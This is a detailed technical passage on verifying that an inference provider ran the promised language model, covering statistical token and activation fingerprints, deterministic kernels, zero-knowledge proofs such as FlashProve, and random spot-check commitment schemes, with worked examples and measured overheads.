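A single token is weak evidence of whether the provider ran the model as specified. On Llama-3.1-8B, the provider's and the verifier's tokens agreed at about 99% of positions in honest runs and at 92% with 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed they agreed at 76%, because many tokens are almost certain regardless of the random numbers.

Suppose a verifier ignores the margins and only counts mismatches, which occur at 1% of positions in honest runs and 8% in dishonest ones. If the positions are independent, eight mismatches in 100 tokens are about 20,000 times as likely from the dishonest provider, and a single mismatch is about 180 times as likely from the honest one. The verifier's tolerance is the number of mismatches it accepts. For 100 tokens, the binomial distribution gives these rates:

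| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mismatches | 7.9% | 98.9% |
| 4 mismatches | 1.8% | 96% |
| 5 mismatches | 0.3% | 91% |
| 6 mismatches | 0.05% | 82% |

More tokens improve both rates at once. At a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, the detection probability is 43% with 30 tokens, 91% with 100 and 99.99% with 300.

The number of tokens the verifier needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in mismatch rates. For 1% false alarms and 99% detection, the normal approximation gives about 150 tokens for the 4-bit weights and about 1,000 for the 8-bit cache, which has mismatches at 3% of positions. If a provider uses the 4-bit model for only one answer in ten, the overall mismatch rate is 1.7% and the verifier needs about 5,800 tokens, unless the answers are long enough to test one by one.

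The measured figures are of the same order of magnitude. Karvonen and colleagues needed 100–500 tokens to detect large deviations in the two 8-billion-parameter models and 1,000–5,000 to detect the 8-bit cache. The next table gives average detection probabilities at false alarm rates below 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their hardest case. These probabilities are calculated from their rescaled AUCs using the standard formula.

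| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 59% | 8% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Detecting 4-bit weights is complete by 1,000 tokens, while detecting the 8-bit cache takes several thousand. Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens. On the same model and measure, Activation-DiFR caught 97% of cases of 4-bit weights from two tokens and over 99% of cases of the 8-bit cache from 16. Activations differ even where the chosen tokens agree, so every position provides evidence.

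Each of these batches was a random sample of tokens from many answers. Mismatches may cluster within an answer, so tokens from a single long answer may be weaker evidence than the same number drawn from many answers. A good result for a batch also does not verify each answer in it.

Detection also depends on how the verifier combines the margins. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect the bug from the average margin. When they set all but the most extreme 0.01% of margins to zero before averaging, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Choosing the right cap on large margins could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

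### Choosing the tolerance, or removing it

Checking more tokens averages out random noise, but not a systematic difference between two honest set-ups. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with a different serving program, HuggingFace's, matched the verifier's tokens at 95% of positions, while the run with the 8-bit cache matched at 96%. A tolerance wide enough to accept the first run would also accept the second. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest baseline, and they let the user decide which differences are acceptable.

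Mixing GPU types in the baseline had a similar effect. The average margin then did not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even with 10,000 tokens, whereas a verifier with the provider's exact set-up detected it with a few thousand. A tolerance fitted to honest runs also gives no worst-case guarantee, so some schemes that commit to the whole computation use proven bounds on rounding error instead.

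The alternative is to make honest runs identical, so that one differing bit proves a deviation. *EigenAI* (2026) argues for this because it settles disputes by comparing independent reruns, and any drift between honest runs would look like fraud. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 of its test answers were then identical. With these kernels, serving 1,000 requests on one GPU took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* itself generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, checks them against a deterministic replay and rolls back on a mismatch. Only requests that need determinism incur the overhead.

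These methods work only if the provider and verifier use the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues fix the order of addition across GPU types, and all seven of their test products were identical on three GPU generations. Their kernels cover the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but not attention or sampling. The kernels run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous method for reproducible results, which is slower than ordinary serving. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead has the verifier reproduce the GPU's matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor, which Cooper and colleagues describe as about ten times slower.

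Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use many kinds of hardware and custom kernels. A deployer who controls both inference and verification can get deterministic results by accepting slower serving, but one who buys inference on an open market has to allow a wider tolerance when comparing fingerprints and check more tokens.

### What the verifier needs

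The verifier needs the exact input as well as the weights, which ordinary clients of closed models lack. The standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make test runs on either side of midnight differ for up to 37.6% of prompts. Such a difference looks like one caused by a hardware fault or a dishonest provider.

At ordinary temperatures, Token-DiFR also needs the seed and the provider's sampling procedure. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* objects that fingerprint schemes such as TOPLOC depend on the provider's cooperation, whereas a client can run a text-only audit without it. Karvonen and colleagues partly answer this objection by auditing at temperature zero, where there is no randomness to share. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B and compared about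 500,000 tokens per service with their own runs. Groq's answers were close to the bf16 reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but the last two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could defeat such an audit by serving the promised model only at temperature zero.

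Prefill takes less computing time than generation, which helps the verifier but also helps a provider who cheats. An activation fingerprint shows that the promised model gives those values when it processes the text, not that it wrote the text. A provider can therefore write the answer with a small model and then run the promised one over it once. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill has 3 to 5 times the throughput of generation. At that rate, if the small model takes a tenth of the time that honest generation would, the two steps together take 30–43% of that time. This suggests that cheating still saves computation, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that the extra work cancels the saving.

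Ong and colleagues acknowledge spoofing as a limitation of TOPLOC, and Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to it. Checking the tokens under a shared seed addresses spoofing directly, since the small model would have to choose the same tokens as the promised one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their checks when the stakes are high.

Speculative decoding complicates this because it is a legitimate technique that resembles the attack. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them in a way that preserves its own output probabilities. Neither TOPLOC nor DiFR has been shown to handle it. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a solution in which the provider records whether each token was accepted, replaced or added at the end of a draft, and the verifier reruns both models.

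The verifier pays little if it checks only a sample. Karvonen and colleagues cite a price of a few dollars per million tokens for generation, at which a batch of 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. Keeping a machine that can hold the model costs more, and a client who rents inference usually doesn't have one.

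## Proving the whole computation cryptographically

Comparing fingerprints requires the weights and a machine large enough to run them, but a client can check a cryptographic proof on an ordinary processor. The client checks the proof against its own input, the answer it received and the provider's commitment to the weights, which stay secret.

The main argument for full proofs is that the client has to trust less. Secure hardware is only as good as its manufacturer's design, auditors can make mistakes or take bribes, and a statistical check has a known detection probability only for deviations that someone has tested. If an answer differs from what the encoded computation gives for the given input and weights, a provider with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of making a sound proof system accept it, whether the provider altered a single token or swapped the model. Honest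 proofs always pass because the encoded computation uses exact whole numbers, so the client doesn't have to set a tolerance or weigh false alarms against detection.

The guarantee applies only to the computation that the designers encoded for the proof system. Most of the difficulty lies in encoding a neural network in a form that is practical to prove. The main objection to full proofs is that the encoded network differs from the one on the provider's servers.

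### Sum-check on a small matrix product

Matrix products make up nearly all the arithmetic, and the sum-check protocol proves them with far less work than computing them. Suppose a provider multiplies a matrix A with rows (1, 2, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 0) by a matrix B with columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 2). It claims that the product C has rows (4, 11) and (4, 7).

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. The provider blends the rows of A with coefficients 1 − 2 = −1 and 2, which gives a = (3, 0, 2, −3). It blends the columns of B with coefficients 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, which gives b = (7, 3, −4, 4). The verifier blends C in both directions and gets the single number 1. If C is right, this must equal the sum of the products of matching entries in a and b, and it does: 21 + 0 − 8 − 12 = 1.
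2. The provider now has to prove a sum of four products. It cuts each list in half and draws a straight line from every entry in the first half to its counterpart in the second. This turns a into (3 − x, −3x) and b into (7 − 11x, 3 + x), which are the first halves at x = 0 and the second halves at x = 1. The provider multiplies matching entries, adds them up and sends the result, g(x) = 21 − 49x + 8x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 21 − 20 = 1.
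3. The verifier picks a random x, say 2. The lists shrink to (1, −6) and (−15, 5), and the claim is now that their products sum to g(2) = −45.
4. The provider halves the lists again and sends h(x) = −15 + 125x − 140x². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −15 − 30 = −45 and picks x = 3. A single product remains, and it should equal h(3) = −900.

The last two entries are −20 and 45, whose product is indeed −900. The verifier can compute each one directly as a weighted sum of the entries of A or B, with weights that depend only on its own random numbers.

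Now suppose the provider claims that the top left entry of C is 5. The blend of C becomes 3, but the two values of the true g add up to 1, so the true g no longer passes. The provider has to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. Unless the verifier picks one of those points, the next claim is also false and the provider has to lie again. At the end, the verifier checks the last claim against the real entries of A and B and rejects it if it is false. Lists of 5,120 entries take 13 rounds, so the probability that a false claim gets through them undetected is at most 26 divided by the size of the field from which the verifier draws its numbers.

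The saving is large for real matrices. One weight matrix in Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 × 27,648 entries, about 142 million. Applying it to 1,024 tokens takes 145 billion multiplications. To prove the result, the provider mainly has to blend the weights, inputs and outputs, which takes about 175 million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the original number. Each of these is much slower than a multiplication in ordinary inference, because field elements are large and GPUs have special circuits for small numbers. Even so, matrix products tend to account for a minor part of the proving time.

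In a network, A usually holds the previous layer's output, which the verifier does not have. The provider therefore runs another sum-check to reduce the claim about a blend of A to a claim about the layer before it, and repeats this back to the input, which the client knows. This chain is the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Shahabi writes in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that the protocol is appealing because the provider commits only to the inputs and outputs, whereas older methods needed a commitment for every intermediate step. Shahabi, who works for Inference Labs, a company that sells proof tools, cites Vitalik Buterin's estimate that this can reduce the overhead of proving a computation from about 100 times to under 15.

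### Rounding, curves and lookup tables

Sum-check handles sums and products, but a network also rounds, divides, takes exponentials and applies activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. None of these operations is a low-degree polynomial, so the provider adds extra values to the trace and proves that they satisfy simple conditions.

An integer model has to scale numbers down and round them after each multiplication, or they would soon exceed the field. To divide 1,000 by 256 and round down, the provider states a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 232, and the verifier checks that 1,000 = 256 × 3 + 232. The equation alone doesn't prove that the quotient is correct, because a cheater could state a quotient of 7 and a remainder of −792. The provider also needs a range proof, which shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. One way is to write the remainder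 as eight binary digits and show that each digit is 0 or 1.

Range proofs cover many other steps. The output y of ReLU for an input x is correct if y is at least 0, y is at least x, and y(y − x) = 0. To prove that a token had the highest score, the provider shows that the token's score minus each other score is at least 0.

For curves, a lookup table is often simpler. The table lists every possible input with its output, and the provider proves that each input-output pair in the trace appears somewhere in the table. Take a table of ReLU with the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a trace that contains (2, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The provider states how often it used each row: 1, 0, 0 and 2 times. The verifier picks a random α, which turns every pair (x, y) into one number t = x + αy, and then a random β. The provider proves that

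the sum of 1/(β − t) over the trace = the sum of (count)/(β − t) over the table.

A false pair such as (−1, 1) adds a fraction to the left side that no choice of counts can match on the right, except at a few values of α and β. Both sides are sums, so sum-check can prove the equation once the provider has committed to the counts and fractions.

These commitments are a large part of the overhead. A processor applies ReLU in one step, while the proof needs extra committed values for every number ReLU is applied to. Lookup tables also grow exponentially with the bit width of the input, from 65,536 rows at 16 bits to over four billion at 32 bits. Designers avoid such large tables by splitting the input. For example, since e^(256a + b) = e^(256a) × e^b, two 256-row tables, a multiplication and a rounding step can replace one table with 65,536 rows.

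### Closing the proof with a polynomial commitment

The example ended by checking −20 and 45 against the real matrices. If B holds the weights, the client has to read all of B to compute 45, which takes time and is impossible when the weights are secret. The client therefore has to get the number from the provider, with evidence that it is right.

A polynomial commitment supplies that evidence. The provider commits to the weights once and can later prove the value of any blend of them the verifier asks for. "Polynomial" refers to the rule that extends a list of numbers to points in between, as the straight lines did above. A simple version uses only a hash tree and an error-correcting code. The code adds redundant entries to each row so that two different rows differ in many places.

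1. The provider arranges the weights in a square grid and encodes each row, so that any two different rows differ in at least half their positions. It hashes each column and publishes the root of the tree.
2. When the verifier asks for a blend, the provider combines all the rows into one, using the coefficients the question calls for, and sends this row.
3. The verifier encodes the row and picks some columns at random. The provider opens them. The verifier blends the entries of each column and compares the result with the encoded row at that position.

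If the provider sent a false row, its encoding differs from the true one in at least half the positions, so each opened column reveals the error with probability at least ½. With forty opened columns, the chance of missing a false row is about one in a trillion. A second blend, with random coefficients, tests whether the provider encoded the grid properly. More elaborate versions fold the long row repeatedly, much as sum-check folds its lists, to send less data.

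Other polynomial commitments use elliptic curves and give much shorter proofs, but a large quantum computer could break the commitments. Some also require a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a framework that avoids a trusted setup and composes proofs recursively. The provider proves that it has checked a set of smaller proofs, and the client checks only the last proof.

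Opened columns contain entries of the encoded weights. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider mixes in random numbers beforehand so that the entries a verifier sees look random.

### From squared activations to language models

SafetyNets, the 2017 system of Ghodsi and colleagues, used sum-check with almost none of this extra machinery. Its networks consisted only of sums and products, because each neuron squared its input instead of applying ReLU and pooling layers added neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum. The client had the weights, so it could do the final check itself without a polynomial commitment. SafetyNets reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits with low overhead for both sides, but Ghodsi and colleagues tested only networks of three and four layers. Proving inference for an existing network required replacing its activations and retraining it, and nobody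 trains large language models with only squared activations and summed pooling.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) kept the language model's own functions and proved them with lookups. Its lookup method, tlookup, processes all the entries of a layer in parallel, which suits a GPU. zkAttn handles the exponentials in attention by splitting each input into digits and looking each digit up in a small table. zkLLM proved one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof hid the weights and took up less than 200 kB, because its commitments use elliptic curves. Around the same time, compilers such as ZKML and ZKTorch made it possible to prove inference for many kinds of network without designing a protocol for each.

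*Range-Arithmetic* (2025) moved away from large tables. It rewrites ReLU and the rounding after each matrix product as arithmetic steps, then proves them with sum-check and range proofs. It joins the range proofs together so that the provider does not have to make one for every number. This avoids both binary encodings of whole computations and high-degree polynomials. The method is designed for blockchains whose members outsource inference, where the time to check a proof matters as much as the time to make one.

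### FlashProve's design

The most capable full-proof system with published measurements is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Its test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model by Meta with 400 billion parameters. (Song's FlashProve-Next, despite its name, proves only a random part of each computation.)

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture layer, a small component called the router scores 128 sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. Another expert processes every token. As a result, only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for each token. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, FlashProve records in the trace only the experts that ran, so the proving work grows with the number of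 active parameters.

The proof must also show that the router chose the correct experts. Otherwise a provider could keep a few experts in memory, send every token to those and still prove each matrix product. FlashProve checks the choice without revealing it, because a client would learn something about the weights if it saw the pattern of chosen experts. FlashProve does not hide the architecture from the client.

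Memory is the other obstacle, because the weights fill about 232 GB even at 4 bits each, nearly three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. FlashProve cuts the model and the trace into segments, keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time. One GPU is then enough, in a host with about 290 GB of memory.

The provider answers the client at once, and separate hardware later recomputes the whole text from the record and proves that the computation was correct. Because the text is already complete, the prover can process all tokens in parallel, as in prefill. However, a client may act on a tampered answer before the check fails. 孙 notes that if an intruder used the answer to smuggle out secrets, a failed proof cannot undo the leak.

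Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and Pogorelec reports that one commitment can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. The limit may exist because each proof uses up some of the random numbers that hide the weights. It hardly matters in practice, because a single GPU at FlashProve's best reliable speed would need almost five years to make 16 million proofs. The provider stores about 2.15 GB for the commitment. At Song's 64 bytes per parameter, the encoded weights of a model this size would take up about 26 terabytes.

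### One proof in 58.8 seconds, or 24 in under four minutes

Batching explains why the headline speed is about 110 tokens per second when proving a request of 1,024 tokens takes almost a minute. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the throughput for three batch sizes on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. The table's times for batches of 1 and 64 follow from that throughput.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per proof |
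|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 58.8 s | 58.8 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221–226 s | 9.3 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

Proving time is roughly a fixed 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. This approximately fits the first two rows and predicts 500 seconds for the third, which actually took 531. Most of the time for a single proof therefore goes into work that a batch can share. According to 孙, all requests in a batch share the data for checking the weight commitment. They probably also share the time spent loading 232 GB of weights onto the GPU. On this fit, throughput would not exceed about 145 tokens per second, however large the batch. The batch of 64 is also unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so 24 is the practical maximum.

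Batching therefore cuts the GPU time per proof to a sixth but makes clients wait longer. A client whose request is proved alone waits about a minute, while each client in a batch of 24 waits nearly four minutes, plus the time the provider takes to collect the requests.

Each request of 1,024 tokens adds 18.78 MB of communication for the client, and each commitment adds 6.5 MB once. The per-request data comes to about 18 kB per token, over two thousand times as much as a TOPLOC fingerprint adds. Checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so extra cores hardly help, and an ordinary laptop should be nearly as fast as a server.

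*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that just one system had proved this model's inference before, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. 孙 identifies the system as VerInf and adds that its proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. FlashProve's proof is 5,000 times smaller. The proving times are harder to compare because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much slower than an H100, and the two systems did not prove quite the same thing.

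### The overhead against plain serving

Anthropic's team measured FlashProve's overhead against an unusual baseline, the GPU time that the serving program vLLM took to prefill the same requests with an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving a batch of 24 took about 72 times as much GPU time. At the heaviest load they tested, where vLLM uses its GPUs most efficiently, the multiple was about 94. At that multiple, a provider would need about 750 more GPUs to prove everything that one busy eight-GPU server could prefill.

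Real answers also require generation, which Karvonen and colleagues estimate is 3 to 5 times slower per token than prefill. In one of the tests below, about 360 of the 1,024 tokens belonged to the reply. Serving such a request without a proof would take 1.7 to 2.4 times as much GPU time as prefill alone, which lowers the overhead from 72 times to between 30 and 42. This figure is rough because the ratio comes from other models, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. With either baseline, FlashProve's overhead is still well above the factor of 15 in Buterin's estimate.

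A plain prefill of one request takes about 0.13 GPU-seconds (9.3 seconds divided by 72). A verifier with the weights and eight H100s could rerun the model in much less time than the 17 seconds it takes to check the proof. The proof is useful because it lets a client check the result without the GPUs or the weights.

### What each proof covers

In the main test, each proof showed only that the first output token after the prompt had the highest score under the committed model. A provider could pass this check and generate the rest of the answer without that model.

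Anthropic's team also tested proofs that cover every token of the reply, and found no measurable increase in proving time over proving one token. This is plausible, because the prover already computes the scores at each position when it runs the model over the whole text. There is thus little reason to prove only one token. Throughput was 39.1 tokens per second counting only the reply tokens that the proof checks, and 110 counting prompt tokens too.

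Checking every token also rules out the prefill attack on activation fingerprints, because a small model would have to pick the promised model's highest-scoring token at each position. But this check limits the provider to answers generated without random sampling. To cover sampled answers, a proof would have to include the random numbers and the rule for applying them, with the seed fixed in advance.

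Requests can be at most 1,024 tokens long, prompt included. This is too short for most current uses of language models and rules out long documents and extended reasoning, unless the provider finds a way to link many proofs.

A proof ties an answer to committed weights but does not show that those weights are a good or costly model. This is why one use Anthropic proposes involves outside evaluators, who could check that clients get the model the evaluators tested. A regulator could also ask a company to account for its hardware by proving the inference it ran. 孙 points out that such proofs show the inference took place but do not rule out that the company was training another model on other machines at the same time.

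Anthropic also suggests that, before a software release, a provider could prove that a given model spent at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in a patch and found none. At 39.1 reply tokens per second, that would take one H100 about seven hours. But the 1,024-token limit would split the search into thousands of short, separate attempts, which is a poor way to look for bugs.

### The security target and the code

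孙 reports that FlashProve's tests targeted 128 bits of security. Razzaq describes the construction behind this figure, which starts from an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the verifier reads only a few random places in the provider's long messages, and uses hash functions to make it non-interactive. Security then depends on the hash function, which the usual analysis treats as perfectly random. No real hash function is, but nobody has broken a well-designed system of this type by attacking a standard hash. Anthropic expects the construction to resist quantum computers.

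If the 128 bits refer to a single attempt, a cheater who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The stated security level of a hash-based proof may also rely on unproved conjectures about error-correcting codes, which let a designer open fewer positions for the same number of bits.

A mistake in the protocol or the code is a more realistic danger than a lucky guess. If the designers forget one range check, a cheater can exploit the gap every time, regardless of how many bits of security the protocol has. The risk is greater here because the AI model Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Constantin explains that the team therefore wrote machine-checked proofs of the main guarantees in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The proofs cover completeness (honest proofs pass), soundness and zero knowledge.

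There are two verifiers, a slow one in Lean that serves as a reference and a fast one in C++. They agreed on every test proof, but that is little evidence of how they would handle a cleverly forged one. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and check that they match the paper.

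The prover is not formally verified. This does not affect soundness, because a client relies only on the verifier, and a faulty prover mostly produces proofs that fail. The provider, however, risks leaking its weights, because proofs made with predictable or reused random numbers could reveal them and still pass every check.

### The integer version

The main objection to full proofs is that they cover a different model from the one people use. Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, while commercial servers run floating-point models. For FlashProve, Anthropic's team converted a third party's published 4-bit weights of Maverick into an integer model. The vLLM server in the speed comparison ran an 8-bit floating-point version, so a proof about the integer model does not directly verify that server's arithmetic.

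This does not make cheating easier. A proof that covers every token of an answer shows the client that the committed integer model would have produced exactly this text, whatever arithmetic the provider used to generate it.

This is a problem for honest providers. Suppose the floating-point model and the integer version prefer the same token at 99% of positions. The chance that they agree throughout a 360-token reply is under 3%, so the provider could not prove more than 97% of its honest answers. Even at 99.99% agreement, nearly 4% of answers would fail. Models that differ in precision are likely to agree less often than that, judging by the 92% agreement that Karvonen and colleagues found for 4-bit weights.

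Anthropic mostly concedes the point in its reply. 孙 lists the difference in arithmetic among FlashProve's remaining limitations. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

The straightforward remedy is to serve the integer version, as Solberg does with an engine built for the purpose. Every honestly computed answer then has a valid proof. However, the provider has to give up its optimized floating-point software, and the developer has to repeat its quality and safety tests on the integer version, because results for the original may not carry over. A designer could also prove only that each token scored within a small margin of the integer model's top-scoring token. This requires only a different range proof, but it reintroduces the tolerance that exact proofs were meant to remove, and a dishonest provider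 could choose any token within the margin.

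## Committing to the whole computation and checking a random part

A provider that cheats to save money has to skip many steps of the computation, so a verifier is likely to catch it by checking a random sample instead of requiring a full proof of every step. The provider first commits to the whole trace of the computation, and the verifier then picks a few parts at random and demands evidence for only those parts. If half of the trace is wrong, ten random picks will all miss the errors only about once in a thousand times.

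Spot checks rely on errors in the trace increasing with the amount of work a provider skips. A part passes if its recorded output follows from its recorded input, and the provider can generally produce such an output only by doing the work. A provider that skips 40% of the work should therefore leave about 40% of the trace wrong, weighting each part by the computation it takes. But a cheater can arrange for some parts to have inputs, such as all zeros, for which finding the correct output takes no work.

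### How many samples the verifier needs

Suppose a fraction σ of the parts is bad and the verifier draws k parts independently, so that it may draw the same part twice. Each draw lands on a good part with probability 1 − σ, and all k draws do so with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The detection probability is therefore

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

To catch a cheater 99% of the time, the verifier needs 7 samples if half the trace is bad, 44 if a tenth is bad and 459 if a hundredth is bad. These counts don't depend on the total number of parts, so for the same bad fraction, a trace with a billion parts needs no more samples than one with a thousand.

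A verifier that never draws the same part twice does slightly better. With M parts, of which b are bad, there are C(M, s) ways to choose s parts and C(M − b, s) ways to choose only good ones. The detection probability is then

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

which for a single bad part is simply s/M. In the largest run in *Seal, Then Sample*, the verifier sampled 3 of 161 candidate segments of a 70-billion-parameter model, so it had a 1.86% chance of finding a single bad segment. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 50% chance and 160 to reach 95%. If 81 of the segments had been bad, the same three samples would have caught the provider 88% of the time.

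Full proofs also test random positions, but their error-correcting codes first spread a single false number over many positions. A raw trace has no such redundancy, so the verifier can catch a single bad segment only by sampling it, however strong the proof of each sampled segment is.

The parts also differ in how much computation they require. If every part were equally likely to be selected, a provider could do the many small parts honestly and skip the few large ones. In FlashProve-Next, Song makes each part's chance of selection proportional to the computation it requires. The model commitment fixes these amounts, so the provider cannot understate the computation for a part it skipped.

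Song also samples separately from three pools: computation on the input, computation of the answer, and the choice of each token. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If there were a single pool, a provider could compute the entire answer with a cheap model and make no more than that 5% incorrect.

### Fixing the trace before the draw

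The provider has to commit to the trace before the sample is drawn, because otherwise it could compute only the sampled parts and invent the rest. The commitment also has to link the parts. If each part had its own copy of its input, that copy might not match the previous part's output, so every part could be correct while the whole computation was wrong. In *Seal, Then Sample*, neighbouring segments share one committed value, and the provider always proves the first and last segments, which tie the trace to the client's prompt and the returned answer.

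Committing first is not enough if the provider derives the sample by hashing its own commitment, because it can privately try new commitments until it gets a favorable sample. *Seal, Then Sample* tests this attack on GPT-2, a small older language model. The attacker faked one value between two segments, which made both segments false, and recommitted until the sample missed both. A single draw of 10 samples from 25 candidates catches this fake 65% of the time, but the attacker succeeded after three attempts on average. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds because it did not require running the model again.

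Outside randomness prevents such retries. After the provider registers its commitment, the client sends a fresh random number, or both sides use the next value of a public random source. The register must accept only one commitment per request, since a provider that registered several could still choose among them after the draw. A provider that refuses to answer after an unlucky draw must also be treated as having failed. *Seal, Then Sample* leaves this register to whoever deploys the scheme, and all its timings come from the schedule that allows retries.

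Song's alternative is to take 105 samples per pool, enough that even 2⁶⁴ retries would not help. When the client supplies the random seed, Song uses 51 samples per pool and a lower security level.

### Proving segments or recomputing single values

In *Seal, Then Sample* and in Song's system, the provider makes a cryptographic proof for the sampled parts, so the verifier does not need the weights. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider opens sampled values and the verifier redoes the arithmetic itself, without such a proof.

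| Design | What the verifier samples | Test | Provider's extra time | Extra bytes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Segments of about half a layer | Llama-2-70B, 3 samples | 1,259 s on a CPU machine | 4.34 MiB |
| Song | Matrix products and other steps, token choices | Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 s on one GPU | 8 MiB |
| Baser and colleagues | Single values in selected layers | LLaMA2-13B | 0.1 s | 880 bytes reported |
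| Anchuri and colleagues | Neurons along a path | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds | About 3 MB (estimate explained below) |

The 1,259 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model do not include the run of the integer version, which took over 13 hours.

A test on the smaller TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 47 segments, shows the resources needed for different amounts of checking. Every row of the next table includes proofs of the first and last segments. The detection probabilities follow from the formula for sampling without replacement.

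| Random samples | Committing and proving | Proof size | Detection, 1 of 45 bad | Detection, 23 of 45 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% | 99.98% |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% | 100% |

Proving five sampled segments takes 22% as long as a full proof and almost always catches a provider that spoiled half the segments. If only one segment is bad, the client's chance of catching it per second of proving is about half what the full proof gives. Proving times do not rise evenly with the number of samples because segments differ in size and each row is a single run.

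The provider can save more time by packing several requests into one trace, because most of the proving time depends on the weights rather than the number of tokens. One proof for twelve short requests took 181.9 seconds, while twelve separate proofs would take about 1,188 seconds. However, the twelve requests share one random sample, so they count as only one audit.

Baser and colleagues avoid most of the proving work. In their scheme, the provider commits to the numbers each layer passes to the next and sends the root of a tree of these commitments. The verifier selects some layers, picks random values in them, recomputes those values from the weights and checks that they match within a tolerance. On LLaMA2-13B, inference took 10.2 seconds. The provider needed another 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the inference time), and the verifier needed 12.2 milliseconds (0.12%) without a GPU.

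The reported 880 bytes per request seem to leave out the data the verifier needs for recomputing. A single token's list in this model has 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The scheme also needs a trusted setup.

If the verifier selects a bad layer with probability p, and a fraction σ of the values in that layer is wrong, then k random values reveal the fault with probability

p × (1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ).

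The probability of detection cannot exceed p, however many values the verifier checks, so the choice of layers matters most. Baser and colleagues use a statistical property of the weights to predict which layers influence the output most. If the verifier always checked only those layers, a provider that knew the rule could cheat in the others without being caught. The verifier therefore uses this selection only part of the time and otherwise picks layers at random. The table shows how many attacks went undetected when the provider knew the policy.

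| Share of audits with the fixed selection | Escaped and changed the output | Escaped, whether or not the output changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| 75% | 4.2% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 100% |

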